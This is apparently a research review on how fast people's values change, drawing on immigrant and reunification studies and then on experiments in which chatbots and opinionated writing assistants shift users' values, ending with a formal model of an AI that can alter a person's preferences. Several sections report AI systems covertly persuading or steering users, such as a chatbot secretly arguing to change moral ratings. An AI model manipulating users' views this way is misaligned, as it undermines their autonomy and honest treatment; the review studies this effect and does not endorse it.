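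*Integration gaps persist despite immigrants’ value assimilation* (Suárez and Hannikainen, 2025) analysed ten rounds of the same survey, from 2002 to 2020, with 261,830 respondents in 27 countries, including 20,796 immigrants. The study compared each immigrant with natives of the same sex, country and five-year age band, and checked whether the differences were smaller among immigrants who had spent a larger share of their lives in the host country.

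They grouped Schwartz's values into four broad kinds. On a standardised scale, immigrants scored 0.33 higher than natives on conservation and 0.24 higher on self-enhancement (success and status). Both gaps were smaller among immigrants who had spent a larger share of their lives in the host country. Immigrants and natives differed little on openness to change and self-transcendence (concern for others), and immigrants' scores on these rose very slightly relative to natives' as that share increased. Even for conservation, where the trend was strongest, that share accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how far immigrants differ from natives.

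Suárez and Hannikainen warn against reading these trends as a record of individuals changing slowly over decades, because a gap between immigrants and natives can also close when natives move towards immigrants. Immigrants who arrived in the 1970s may also have brought different values from those who arrived in the 2010s, and people who never felt at home may have left before anyone surveyed them. Another problem is that time is measured as the share of life spent in the host country, which mixes the effect of arriving young with the effect of staying long. For example, a 20-year-old who arrived at 10 and a 60-year-old who arrived at 30 have both spent half their lives there. Cheung and colleagues separated these two effects.

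Differences in how people use rating scales might also explain part of the gap, since immigrants' raw averages were higher than natives' on all four kinds of values. They do not easily explain the trends, because if newcomers had rated everything highly at first and gradually stopped, their scores would have fallen relative to natives' on all four, but they rose on two.

Sharing natives' values did not seem to bring immigrants much practical benefit, since differences in values explained little of the gap between immigrants and natives in employment or social life. However, immigrants' stronger conservation values accounted for about half of the gap in political participation.

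### Speed by trait and age

Identification with a host culture seems to grow over years. Even for people who moved to Vancouver as small children, the estimated gain was only about half a point per decade, and it could grow without weakening their attachment to their heritage culture. Immigrants' emotional patterns move closer to the host population's with exposure, but researchers can't tell how long that takes by comparing people surveyed only once.

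Values can change within a year. Bardi and colleagues note that earlier studies found meaningful changes over intervals of nine months or more, while changes over three months fitted Schwartz's circle less clearly. But the Ingrian Finns' early changes were fading a year later, so a survey in the first year after a move poorly predicts what a migrant will value in the fifth. Change towards the host country's values is harder to find. The best evidence of such a shift within 18 months comes from the Polish panel. The European surveys are consistent with a weak trend over much of a lifetime, probably partly due to selection.

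Age affects how closely migrants end up identifying with the host culture. We don't know whether it affects their values in the same way, because the panels that tracked values through a move or a new career followed adults, most of them young. The Dutch panel described earlier, in which values mostly settled after people reached their fifties, suggests that younger migrants would change more, but its members had not migrated. Someone who emigrates at 40 will probably keep most of the priorities they arrive with. Their children may not, and differences between parents and children are one way whole groups change.

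## How fast groups revise their norms

The average opinion in a group can change because members change their minds, or because older members die and younger people with different views take their place. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same span of years. It can reverse a group's opinion even if no one changes their mind.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 400 approve of unmarried couples living together. Over ten years, 150 of the oldest residents die, of whom only 30 approved. Another 150 people come of age, of whom 120 approve. Approval rises from 40% to 49% even though nobody has changed their mind. If a survey then finds 60% approval, the other 11 points must have come from people who changed their minds. Replacement of older residents by younger ones is slow because only a small part of the population turns over each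 year, whereas people can change their minds at any time.

In the panel surveys described earlier, few adults changed their views lastingly, which suggests that norms change mostly because younger generations replace older ones. This matters for aligning an AI with a population's future preferences. Where replacement drives the change, many people who hold the new view never held the old one, so they did not reach it by adapting.

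Surveys of opinion are also only indirect evidence about norms, because people may keep following a norm that most of them privately dislike.

### Two generations in East London

Migrant families show replacement up close, because the children grow up among different people than their parents did. *How Do People Become W.E.I.R.D.?* (Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain, 2016) compared 286 residents of East London. (The acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Of these, 108 had grown up in Bangladesh and moved to Britain after the age of 14, 79 had grown up in Britain with parents from Bangladesh, and 99 had parents who had also grown up in Britain.

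Participants rated statements about individualism and collectivism, such as "Parents and children must stay together as much as possible". They chose a pair of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the most important person in their lives. They also rated explanations that attributed other people's behaviour to either their character or their circumstances. For example, the sprinter Ben Johnson might have taken steroids because he was driven to win or because athletics had become too competitive.

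The first generation differed from the non-migrants on four measures in the way the researchers had predicted. The original table swapped two of the closeness averages, and *Correction* (Mesoudi, Magid and Hussain, 2018) fixed the error. The last column below shows the difference between the two Bangladeshi generations divided by the difference between the first generation and the non-migrants.

| Average score, from 1 to 7 | First generation | Second generation | Non-migrants | Share of gap closed |
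|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collectivism | 6.29 | 5.93 | 5.45 | 43% |
| Closeness to one other person | 4.93 | 4.84 | 4.18 | 12% |
| Explaining behaviour by circumstances | 5.16 | 4.87 | 4.38 | 37% |
| Explaining behaviour by character | 4.94 | 5.14 | 5.27 | 61% |

The percentages are less exact than they look. The two Bangladeshi generations clearly differed only in collectivism. On the other three measures, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Collectivism is also the measure closest to a value in the sense used here, since the two measures of how people explain behaviour concern habits of thought.

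The remaining tests showed no clear differences between the groups. First-generation migrants scored slightly higher on individualism than the non-migrants, although the researchers had expected the reverse.

The second generation were not the children of the migrants in the study, and they were on average 13 years younger than the first generation. Age may therefore explain some of the difference between the generations. No one surveyed the migrants before they left Bangladesh, so self-selection may have played a part here too.

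Mesoudi and colleagues also tried to find out how people had acquired these traits. Psychologists distinguish vertical transmission, from parents to children, from horizontal transmission, from peers and the media. Collectivism was higher among people who were more religious and saw more of their relatives, and it also depended on the country where they had grown up, which suggests both kinds of transmission. Individualism was associated with signs of horizontal transmission, such as reading British newspapers. If the researchers are right, traits that people learn mainly from their parents should change more slowly than those they pick up from peers and the media. But these are correlations, and people who value family may visit their relatives more for that reason.

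### What other migrant groups show

The London results fit a wider pattern. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (Mesoudi, 2018) reviewed studies from psychology, sociology and economics that compared successive generations of migrants. People who migrate after childhood rarely adopt the host country's values completely. Their children often move part of the way toward those values, in many cases about halfway. Non-Western migrants to Denmark, Norway and Sweden trusted others much less than the locals did, and the second generation typically fell in between.

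The pace depends heavily on the trait. Among Tongan Americans born in the United States, the estimated rate of acculturation ranged from about zero for customs of adoption between siblings to 0.87 for the ranking of family lines. In East London, second-generation migrants saw about as many relatives each week as the first generation (7.1 and 7.3, compared with 3.1 for non-migrants), although they were less collectivist than the first. A single acculturation rate for a group would hide these differences. Mesoudi also describes his selection of studies as not exhaustive.

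### Four generations in the United States

Most research on immigrants stops at the second generation. *Culture* (Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli, 2014) also looks at later generations, using the US General Social Survey from 1978 to 2012, which records where respondents, their parents and their grandparents were born. The paper examines how immigrants from nine European countries or regions, and their descendants, answered 26 questions on topics such as trust, religion, abortion and the role of women.

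For each question, the researchers estimated the gap between each generation from each place of origin and the fourth-generation average across all origins, after adjusting for income, education and other circumstances. They did this separately for three decades, which gave 27 cases for most questions. They then counted the cases in which the first generation's gap had shrunk by at least half.

Mesoudi's review reports that 13 of the 26 attitudes had moved at least halfway by the second generation, and 23 by the fourth. The 2014 paper's own table shows a slower start. If an attitude counts as converging when the gap had halved in at least half of the cases, only 5 were converging by the second generation, but 24 were by the fourth. On whether most people can be trusted, the gap had halved in 44% of cases by the second generation and 81% by the fourth. On belief in life after death, the figures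 were 41% and 48%. On either count, a study that stopped at the children of migrants would have missed much of the change.

However, the method may exaggerate convergence. The survey reached far fewer first-generation immigrants than fourth-generation people, and averages from small samples vary more by chance. Sampling error may therefore explain part of some first-generation gaps, and it would shrink in the larger fourth-generation samples even if the true gaps stayed the same. The gaps are also measured from the fourth generation's own average, so some fourth-generation groups were bound to be near it.

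Comparing generations within the same decade causes another problem. An Irish immigrant interviewed in 1986 may have arrived after the Second World War, while the great-grandparents of a fourth-generation Irish American interviewed that year probably arrived decades earlier, when Ireland was different. *Culture* (Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli, 2019), a later version of the paper, deals with this by building an artificial family line. The line starts with immigrants born around the turn of the twentieth century, treats second-generation Americans born about 25 years later as their children, and continues to the fourth generation. *Culture* also adds Mexican immigrants and drops some of the European groups.

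The later version confirms that views about cooperation, such as whether other people are trustworthy, fair and helpful, converge thoroughly but late, but other rankings changed. Views on premarital sex and redistribution were among the fastest to converge in the 2014 version, while sexual morality and the role of government were among the slowest in the later one. Views on divorce law went from slowest in 2014 to fastest in one revision. The evidence that traits change at different speeds is therefore stronger than the evidence about which traits change quickly.

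Giavazzi and colleagues explain the differences by what children gain and lose when they adopt the majority's attitudes. A child who adopts the majority's habits of trust can deal more easily with most people around her. Adopting the majority's religion brings fewer practical benefits and may lose her the approval of her parents, who work harder to pass on the beliefs they care about most. This explanation fits the late but thorough convergence on cooperation, but it is less convincing for attitudes whose measured rate of convergence depends on how the researchers arrange the data.

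### What halving a gap means in years

Suppose 70% of a host population and 30% of newly arrived migrants approve of some practice, and that each generation closes half of the remaining gap. The gap of 40 points shrinks to 20 among the migrants' children, 10 among their grandchildren and 5 among their great-grandchildren. In general, if each generation closes a share c of the gap, then

share of the gap left after n generations = (1 − c)^n

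With c at one half, an eighth remains after three generations. At 25 to 30 years each, that is 75 to 90 years.

The result depends heavily on c. After three generations, 19% of the gap would remain at the London study's rate for collectivism, and 68% at the rate for closeness. There is also no reason to expect c to stay constant, as the late convergence on trust shows.

The formula also holds the host population's views constant. If both groups changed in the same direction, their views could shift a lot without the gap between them closing.

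### How conformity could spread a norm

These studies describe averages and don't explain how an individual adopts a new norm. In Mesoudi's model, people are conformist learners, meaning they are more likely to copy the most common behaviour than they would be if they copied someone at random.

Imagine a migrant who has always kept her shoes on indoors. She visits ten households, and in seven of them people take their shoes off. If she copied one household at random, she would have a 70% chance of taking hers off. A conformist learner has a higher chance. In the model, when one behaviour is more common than any other,

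chance of adopting the most common behaviour = p + a(1 − p)

If 70% of the people someone observes take their shoes off (p = 0.7), and her strength of conformity (a) is 0.2 on a scale from 0 (copying a random person) to 1 (always following the majority), her chance of doing the same rises to 76%. If everyone learns this way from a sample that mirrors the population, the share who take their shoes off goes from 70% to 76% in one round and to about 81% in the next.

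Suppose some people mix only with those who already behave as they do. Someone who visits only shoes-on households sees no majority for taking shoes off, so conformity doesn't push her to change. If half of all learning happens in such uniform circles, the first round raises the share who take their shoes off to 73% instead of 76%. In the American study, groups that lived in more segregated neighbourhoods had converged on fewer attitudes, but a comparison of nine origins is weak evidence.

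Mesoudi built the model to explain why migration doesn't erase the differences between societies. In one version, five societies start with different customs, and a tenth of all people move at random in each time step. Without conformity, the differences vanish within 30 steps. When the strength of conformity (a) is 0.2 and each person learns from five others, substantial differences last indefinitely, because newcomers and their descendants adopt the local custom fast enough to offset the mixing caused by migration.

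The same mechanism can also destroy a norm. In another version of the model, a cooperative society receives a steady flow of uncooperative migrants. Conformity protects cooperation while most people cooperate, but works against it if cooperators become a minority. Cooperation disappeared in about 100 steps when conformity was present but too weak to protect it, compared with several thousand steps when there was no conformity.

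This shows what conformity could do. Experiments in other settings suggest that people conform, but Mesoudi says no empirical research has examined how individual migrants change their beliefs or practices by learning from the community around them. Migrants might instead copy whoever seems successful, or learn mainly from teachers or celebrities, and some of these mechanisms would produce similar averages.

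### East Germans after reunification

In 1990 the institutions around some 16 million East Germans changed, while most of them stayed where they were. Their experience usefully complements evidence from migrants, who may have picked a country that suited them. It also resembles that of people whose society adopts a new technology, who also experience the change without moving.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, especially in the older cohorts, who had lived longest under communism. The gap was narrowing, and the economists projected that it would close in one to two generations.

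The projection rested on surveys from 1997 and 2002 and assumed that convergence would continue at the same speed. A follow-up in 2023 added the same survey's answers from 2017. The survey asked whether the state or private parties should be responsible for the financial security of five groups, including the sick, the old and the unemployed. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to say the state. The gap narrowed by about 4 to 6 points over the next five years, but on four of the five questions it narrowed by less than that over the following fifteen. At that later pace, the gap on support for the sick would take another 98 years to close.

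The exception was support for the unemployed, where the gap fell by a further 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017. But among people who answered in all three years, it fell by only 0.5 points, so most of the later convergence came from cohort replacement. Between 1997 and 2002, by contrast, the same people had moved closer together on several questions.

Parents also slowed replacement by passing on their views. Among Germans born between 1990 and 1999, those with a parent from East Germany were more likely to want the state to support families and the old. Being born in the east made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for parents' origins. The sample had fewer than 900 people, and having an eastern parent had a clear effect on only two of the five questions. Still, the finding suggests that a political system can shape the opinions of people who never lived under it.

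These figures imperfectly measure how fast people adapt. The first survey came seven years after reunification, so it missed any immediate changes. Unemployment was higher in the east, which gave people there a practical reason to want more state support and explains part of the gap. West Germans also came to favour the state more between 1997 and 2017, which explains part of the narrowing.

Still, convergence slowed, so a trend's first few years may be a poor guide to later change. The people most ready to change may do so early, leaving those who change little. A forecast based on the early movers would then overestimate how much people's preferences will change.

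### A fast change: same-sex marriage

Norms can also change much faster than any of these examples. Gallup polls found that support among US adults for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, a span of about one generation.

Cohort replacement alone can't explain a rise of that size. Even if young people had replaced two-fifths of all adults over that time, and were 60 points more favourable than those they replaced, support would have risen by only 24 points. The other 19 points would still have come from people who changed their minds. The panels described earlier, which followed individuals, also found signs of lasting change on gay rights among people of all ages.

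If people had simply conformed to the national majority, support would have fallen, because supporters were a minority for most of the period before 2011. People may have conformed instead to friends and colleagues among whom support was already common, or they may have responded to arguments, court rulings, or a relative who came out. Mixing with similar people, which slows the spread of a majority's norm, can help a minority's norm grow.

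Even a shift this fast can happen without a change in values, since someone who valued commitment and fairness all along could have switched sides after getting to know a couple who wanted to marry.

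## How technology, and AI in particular, changes people's values

Technology can also change people's norms, often without anyone persuading them. A new device alters what people can do, what they must give up to do it, or whom they depend on, and they adjust their rules of conduct in response. Philosophers call this techno-moral change.

The simplest way technology changes values is by giving people new options. When every telephone hung on a wall, nobody could blame a friend for being out of reach on a walk. Now that most people carry a phone, being out of reach is a choice they may have to explain. Technology can also make a norm easier or harder to break. Insulting a stranger from an anonymous account has almost no consequences for the person doing it, so people are less polite online.

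Technology changes relationships too. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that American car salespeople bargained more honestly once customers could compare prices online and hang up on an unpleasant negotiation. New images can also change how people see a moral question. Ultrasound shows expectant parents their fetus as a separate being and as a possible patient about whom they may have to make decisions.

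### The pill and the ventilator

By some estimates, effective contraception cut the chance of an unwanted pregnancy from about 85% a year to below 5%. Fear of pregnancy had been one reason for condemning sex before marriage, and as the risk fell, the norm weakened in many countries. The norm could weaken without any change in values, because a woman who had always wanted both intimacy and a say in when she had children could now have both.

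The change also affected the norm against having children outside marriage. The economist Marina Adshade argues that some people who took advantage of the looser rules had such children because they used no contraception or it failed, and that the stigma faded as these families became more common. Someone forecasting from the technology alone would probably have expected fewer of these births and seen no reason for attitudes towards them to soften.

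Lower costs may not be the only reason technology changes people's values. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and co-authors studied the pill, the early pregnancy test and brain death. They argue that new technologies also leave people unsure what is right, so that they have to work it out.

Brain death shows this well. When someone's brain stops working, they normally stop breathing, and then their heart stops. A mechanical ventilator can keep the body going, which also preserves organs for transplant. Doctors therefore had to decide whether a patient in this state was alive, a question that had hardly arisen before. A new definition of death, based on the brain, came to prevail. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* argues that new concepts like this one help determine a technology's moral effect. The rule against killing patients for their organs could stay as strict as ever, because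 it no longer covered patients declared brain dead. Here too, people may have applied old values to a new situation.

Conversational AI can change people's values through the same routes. For example, it adds the option of asking for advice at any hour. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that getting advice from a chatbot can influence how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. AI can also affect what people see. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and they changed their answer about a third of the time when a biased AI disagreed with them.

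Unlike a pill or a ventilator, a chatbot can also discuss a decision with the person who has to make it, and its replies bring up some considerations and leave out others.

### Ten minutes with a neutral chatbot

The most direct evidence about values comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the experiment with 200 American adults mentioned earlier. In each of three rounds, participants read a dilemma posted on Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and answered 19 of the 57 items in the newest of Schwartz's questionnaires. Every dilemma set someone's own interests against the claims of others. In one, a better-paid job in another city would mean leaving a place that the person's partner liked. In another, a 23-year-old who paid half the family's rent and looked after a younger sibling had signed a lease two hours away. The order of the dilemmas varied between participants.

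Participants encountered AI only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each) for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything, and didn't mention any values in the instructions. The other 50 people read an AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

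The researchers then scored how far each person put personal concerns ahead of social ones. After subtracting the person's average rating, they calculated

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

The 4 and 3 are the numbers of items that measured each of those two kinds of value. A score of zero means equal weight on personal and social concerns. To isolate the effect of chatting, the researchers subtracted the change among the people who had only read from the change in each chat group.

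On a six-point scale, personal focus rose 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than among the readers, 0.38 more in the Claude group and 0.31 more in the Gemini group. These differences are 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about as large as those in earlier experiments designed to change people's values. All four groups initially gave more weight to social concerns than to personal ones, but the three chat groups ended up giving more weight to personal concerns.

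Most of the shift came from participants placing more value on success and status, known as self-enhancement. They did not care much less about other people, and their scores for concern for others fell mainly because of the scoring method. The chat groups' ratings rose slightly overall after they talked to the models, so subtracting each person's average lowered any score that had not risen.

After the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, none of the chat groups differed clearly from the readers. About a third of this narrowing came from the readers, whose personal focus had kept rising. The chat groups had fallen only part of the way back to where they started. Something other than the chats, perhaps the repeated advice-giving, may therefore have shifted everyone's focus. The experiment could also have missed a small lasting effect, because with 50 people in each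 group, it could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.37 points between two chat groups.

The cause of the shift is less clear. The chat groups spent nearly four minutes longer on the second round than the readers did, so extra time thinking about the dilemma may explain some of the effect. The researchers suggest that the models passed on a Western emphasis on personal achievement, which earlier studies had found in their answers. That would explain why three companies' models moved people in the same direction, but the experiment did not test it. How much participants liked or trusted the AI did not predict how far they shifted, so a developer could not detect this kind of influence from satisfaction scores.

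The value priorities shifted for a few minutes, which suggests a change in value states rather than traits. A shift that short can still affect a decision. If Alice asks her assistant at six o'clock whether to take a new job and replies to the employer at ten past, she decides while her priorities are still shifted.

Some brief influences on values last longer. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites an experiment without AI in which a 30-minute exercise, meant to make people care more about others, still had an effect four weeks later. Unlike the chatbots, the exercise was designed to change a specific value.

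### A persuasive chat, two weeks later

A chatbot instructed to persuade may have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

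The chatbot discussed four of the acts with each participant and secretly tried to change their ratings. If the participant had rated an act above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person who did it. If the rating was below 5, it drew attention to the harm. For the other four acts, the chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

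| Average rating of immorality | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chat about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and grew. But the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion. Someone who normally rates an act 6 may rate it 8 once, and will probably rate it lower the next time.

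The researchers checked for this by looking separately at acts that people had rated above 5 but had not discussed. Those ratings held steady during the session, so the chatbot's immediate effect seems real. Over the next two weeks, however, they fell, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had defended stayed about the same, so the difference the chatbot had made shrank. Some of it may well have lasted, but comparing ratings from before the chat with those from two weeks later overstates how much.

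The term "moral values" in the title is also too strong. Participants changed their judgments of particular acts, but mostly did not change how much punishment they thought the acts deserved. Someone can value fairness as highly as before and still decide that this manager had an excuse. To show that values had changed, the researchers would have needed to find the same leniency or strictness in cases the chatbot had never mentioned.

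Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence, but the researchers did not ask them directly whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

An AI system can change people's opinions just by suggesting the next few words as they write. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

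*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with a total of 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured it. Those who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Showing people a list of the same arguments before they wrote had a weaker effect.

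Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, so they could see how each person changed. Again, people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, and those who wrote without it did not. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the first experiment found a shift even among the roughly 30% of assistant users who had accepted none of the suggestions.

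People rarely noticed this influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers a possible reason, based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers put much of the effort they would have spent finding their own ideas into reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

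These experiments changed opinions on single issues, but they measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows how long the changes last. That probably depends on the mechanism. The changes could last if people infer their opinion from what they have just written, or adjust it to avoid contradicting themselves. If instead the assistant's arguments are just the ones that come to mind most easily when the survey starts, the effect should fade as people think of other things. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

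### Western style from an Indian keyboard

An AI assistant can favour one culture even if nobody intended it to. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Just over half had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

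The Indian and American essays became more alike when people wrote with AI suggestions. On a measure of similarity where 1 means identical in meaning, the average Indian and American essays on the same topic scored 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Most of this change came from the Indian essays. A simple statistical model could identify which country an essay came from 91% of the time without AI and 84% of the time with it. For the emails, which didn't mention foods or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

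Essays written with AI also lost detail. Indians writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those using AI suggestions wrote about family gatherings, sweets and gifts. The evidence that people's preferences changed is much weaker. Sushi was the favourite food in three of the Indian essays written with AI and none of those written without it, but the share of Indians who chose Christmas was almost the same (14% with AI and 13% without).

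The essays converged partly because the same model wrote much of both groups' text, about half of the Indian essays and two-fifths of the American ones. Readers may well take their idea of Diwali from such essays. But the convergence doesn't show that the writers had acquired a new style, because nobody asked them to write again without help. Agarwal and colleagues did give participants a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, on which the two groups differed on eight of ten values, but they used it to check that the groups were culturally distinct, not to measure change.

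### From days to months

An assistant that Alice uses for years could affect her in ways a single session would not reveal. Small shifts might accumulate, or the assistant might affect her less as she gets used to it. Experiments have begun to follow people for longer, but they have mostly tracked how people feel about AI, not what they value.

Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no such information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. But every group used a chatbot, so comparing the groups cannot show whether these changes came from using one for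 five days or from answering the same questions five times.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) tracked how people who already had AI companions perceived a new chatbot that they talked to once a week for a month. Neither study shows whether people's priorities changed, and even a month is short for research on values.

### How far using AI resembles migration

Acculturation depends on continuous contact with another culture, and contact with AI is frequent. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and their participants had used generative AI for about two years on average.

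It is harder to say whether AI systems have a culture. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes an opinion piece by the psychologist Yalda Daryani and colleagues, who reviewed recent studies and concluded that language models favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. If so, users could adopt these values from the models. The closest parallel in migration research may be the teenager who adopts a foreign culture from a distance.

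Some lessons from migrants do apply to AI users, including one about when to measure values. The Ingrian Finns' early changes in values were fading by their second year in Finland, and the shift in personal focus had largely gone by the next task. The causes were probably different, but in both cases a survey taken at the height of the change would have poorly predicted what people valued later.

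People can also adopt one part of a culture without the rest, as when an immigrant comes to feel Canadian but keeps their old values. Similarly, Indian users' emails may become more American without their values changing, so a company that notices the change in emails would have to measure values separately.

Self-selection will also be a problem for research on AI, as it is for research on migrants. If heavy users value success more than light users do, AI may have changed them, or ambitious people may use it more. The experiments described above avoid this problem by assigning people to conditions at random, but they are too short to show lasting change. To study the effects of years of ordinary use, researchers would need to measure people's values before they started using AI, and it is too late to do that for the hundreds of millions of people who already use it.

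The pace at which migrants' values change is a much poorer guide to how fast AI will change people's values. Migrants have practical reasons to change, because their old priorities become harder to live by and their children can gain from fitting in. Someone who starts using a chatbot can live much as before and gains little by agreeing with it. This suggests that AI will change lasting values more slowly than migration does.

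AI complicates this by adapting to its user. A migrant's host population has its own customs whether or not she likes them, and a conformist learner would copy the majority. *We Shape AI, and Thereafter AI Shape Us* names conformity as one of two main ways AI influences people, the other being contagion, as when a mood spreads from one person to another. But someone alone with an assistant has no majority to observe, and the assistant's replies partly reflect what that person has told it. If Alice's assistant mostly echoes her, talking to it may strengthen the values she already has, and two users with opposite values could end up further apart.

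The values that a model expresses depend on how people ask. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) had GPT-4o answer 72 survey questions as if it were a person from the United States, China, Japan or India. For all four countries, its answers were closer to those of real people when it reasoned first than when it only picked an option. Because the model was told which country to imitate, the study shows how well it can imitate people from that country, not which values it expresses by default. Migrants differ from models here, because they cannot get a different host culture by rephrasing a question.

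The evidence is mixed on how much this adaptation adds to AI's influence. Akbulut and colleagues found that personalisation had less effect than repeated use on how people saw the chatbot. They also cite conflicting results on persuasion. In one study, tailoring political arguments to the listener had only a small effect compared with other properties of the model. In another, tailored marketing, health and political messages were significantly more persuasive. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's advice reused words and ideas from their own conversations, yet all three chat groups moved towards personal concerns, so AI may push users in the same direction even when it adapts to each one.

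AI also reaches people who stay where they are, as reunification reached East Germans. Researchers could compare East Germans with West Germans, but if nearly everyone uses similar AI assistants, there may be no comparison group left. AI may even change the record of what people used to think. Daryani's colleague Morteza Dehghani warns of a loop in which text written with AI becomes training data for later models, so each generation of models learns from people whom the previous generation influenced.

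It is also unclear how age affects changes in people's values. The two studies of age at arrival reached different conclusions about whether people who move as children take up a new culture faster. The experiments on AI and values involved adults, and a child who grows up with an assistant may not respond as a 23-year-old in Hong Kong did to five minutes of argument.

The most important gap in the evidence is that no generation has yet grown up with assistants like ChatGPT. Among migrants, much of the change in a group's values appears only in later generations. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the oldest children who have never lived without it have just turned four. Researchers can simulate populations of AI users in the meantime, but they have to assume how strongly an assistant influences people. Data on people who grew up with assistants would help them measure that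 influence.

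## A formal model of preferences that an AI can influence

Even if researchers could measure exactly how an assistant changes its users, its developer would still have to decide whether it should serve the preferences users had before or the ones they have now. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to study this decision on its own. They assume the developer already knows every set of preferences a person could come to have and how each of the AI's actions would affect those preferences, so any remaining difficulty cannot be due to missing data.

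### Adding preferences to a decision process

The model extends a Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that makes a series of choices. Such a process has four parts, written ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. For a heating system that adjusts a living room's temperature every hour, S is the set of possible states, which are the room temperatures. A is the set of actions, such as turning the heater up or down. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. R is the reward function, which scores each step, for example by how comfortable the person in the room feels. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

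A policy is a rule for picking an action in every situation. The horizon, H, is the number of steps the system plans for, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over that horizon.

After a winter at 24°C, someone may find 20°C cold, although they used to find it comfortable. Their reward function has changed, and the heating system changed it. An ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward function for room temperatures leaves this out. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

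⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ is the set of mindsets the person could be in, and each mindset θ has its own reward function R_θ. T now gives the probability of the next state and the next mindset together, so the system's actions can change both.

In this model, a mindset includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning what people want can't cleanly separate the three. A change of mindset may therefore be only a passing mood or a new belief, not a change in values.

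A developer can treat the mindset as one more part of the state, like the temperature. Carroll and colleagues prove that one can rewrite any DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP this way, once the developer has chosen how to score a whole history of states, mindsets and actions. But someone who is now used to 24°C would score an evening at 20°C differently than they would have last autumn, and the developer still has to decide which score counts.

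### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural mindset. Bob's two mindsets score the AI's actions very differently:

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
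| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

(The scores for doing nothing come from a second example in the paper's appendix, which has the same mathematics.)

Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he comes to believe them, while influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous, so the developer has to decide how to weigh his two reward functions.

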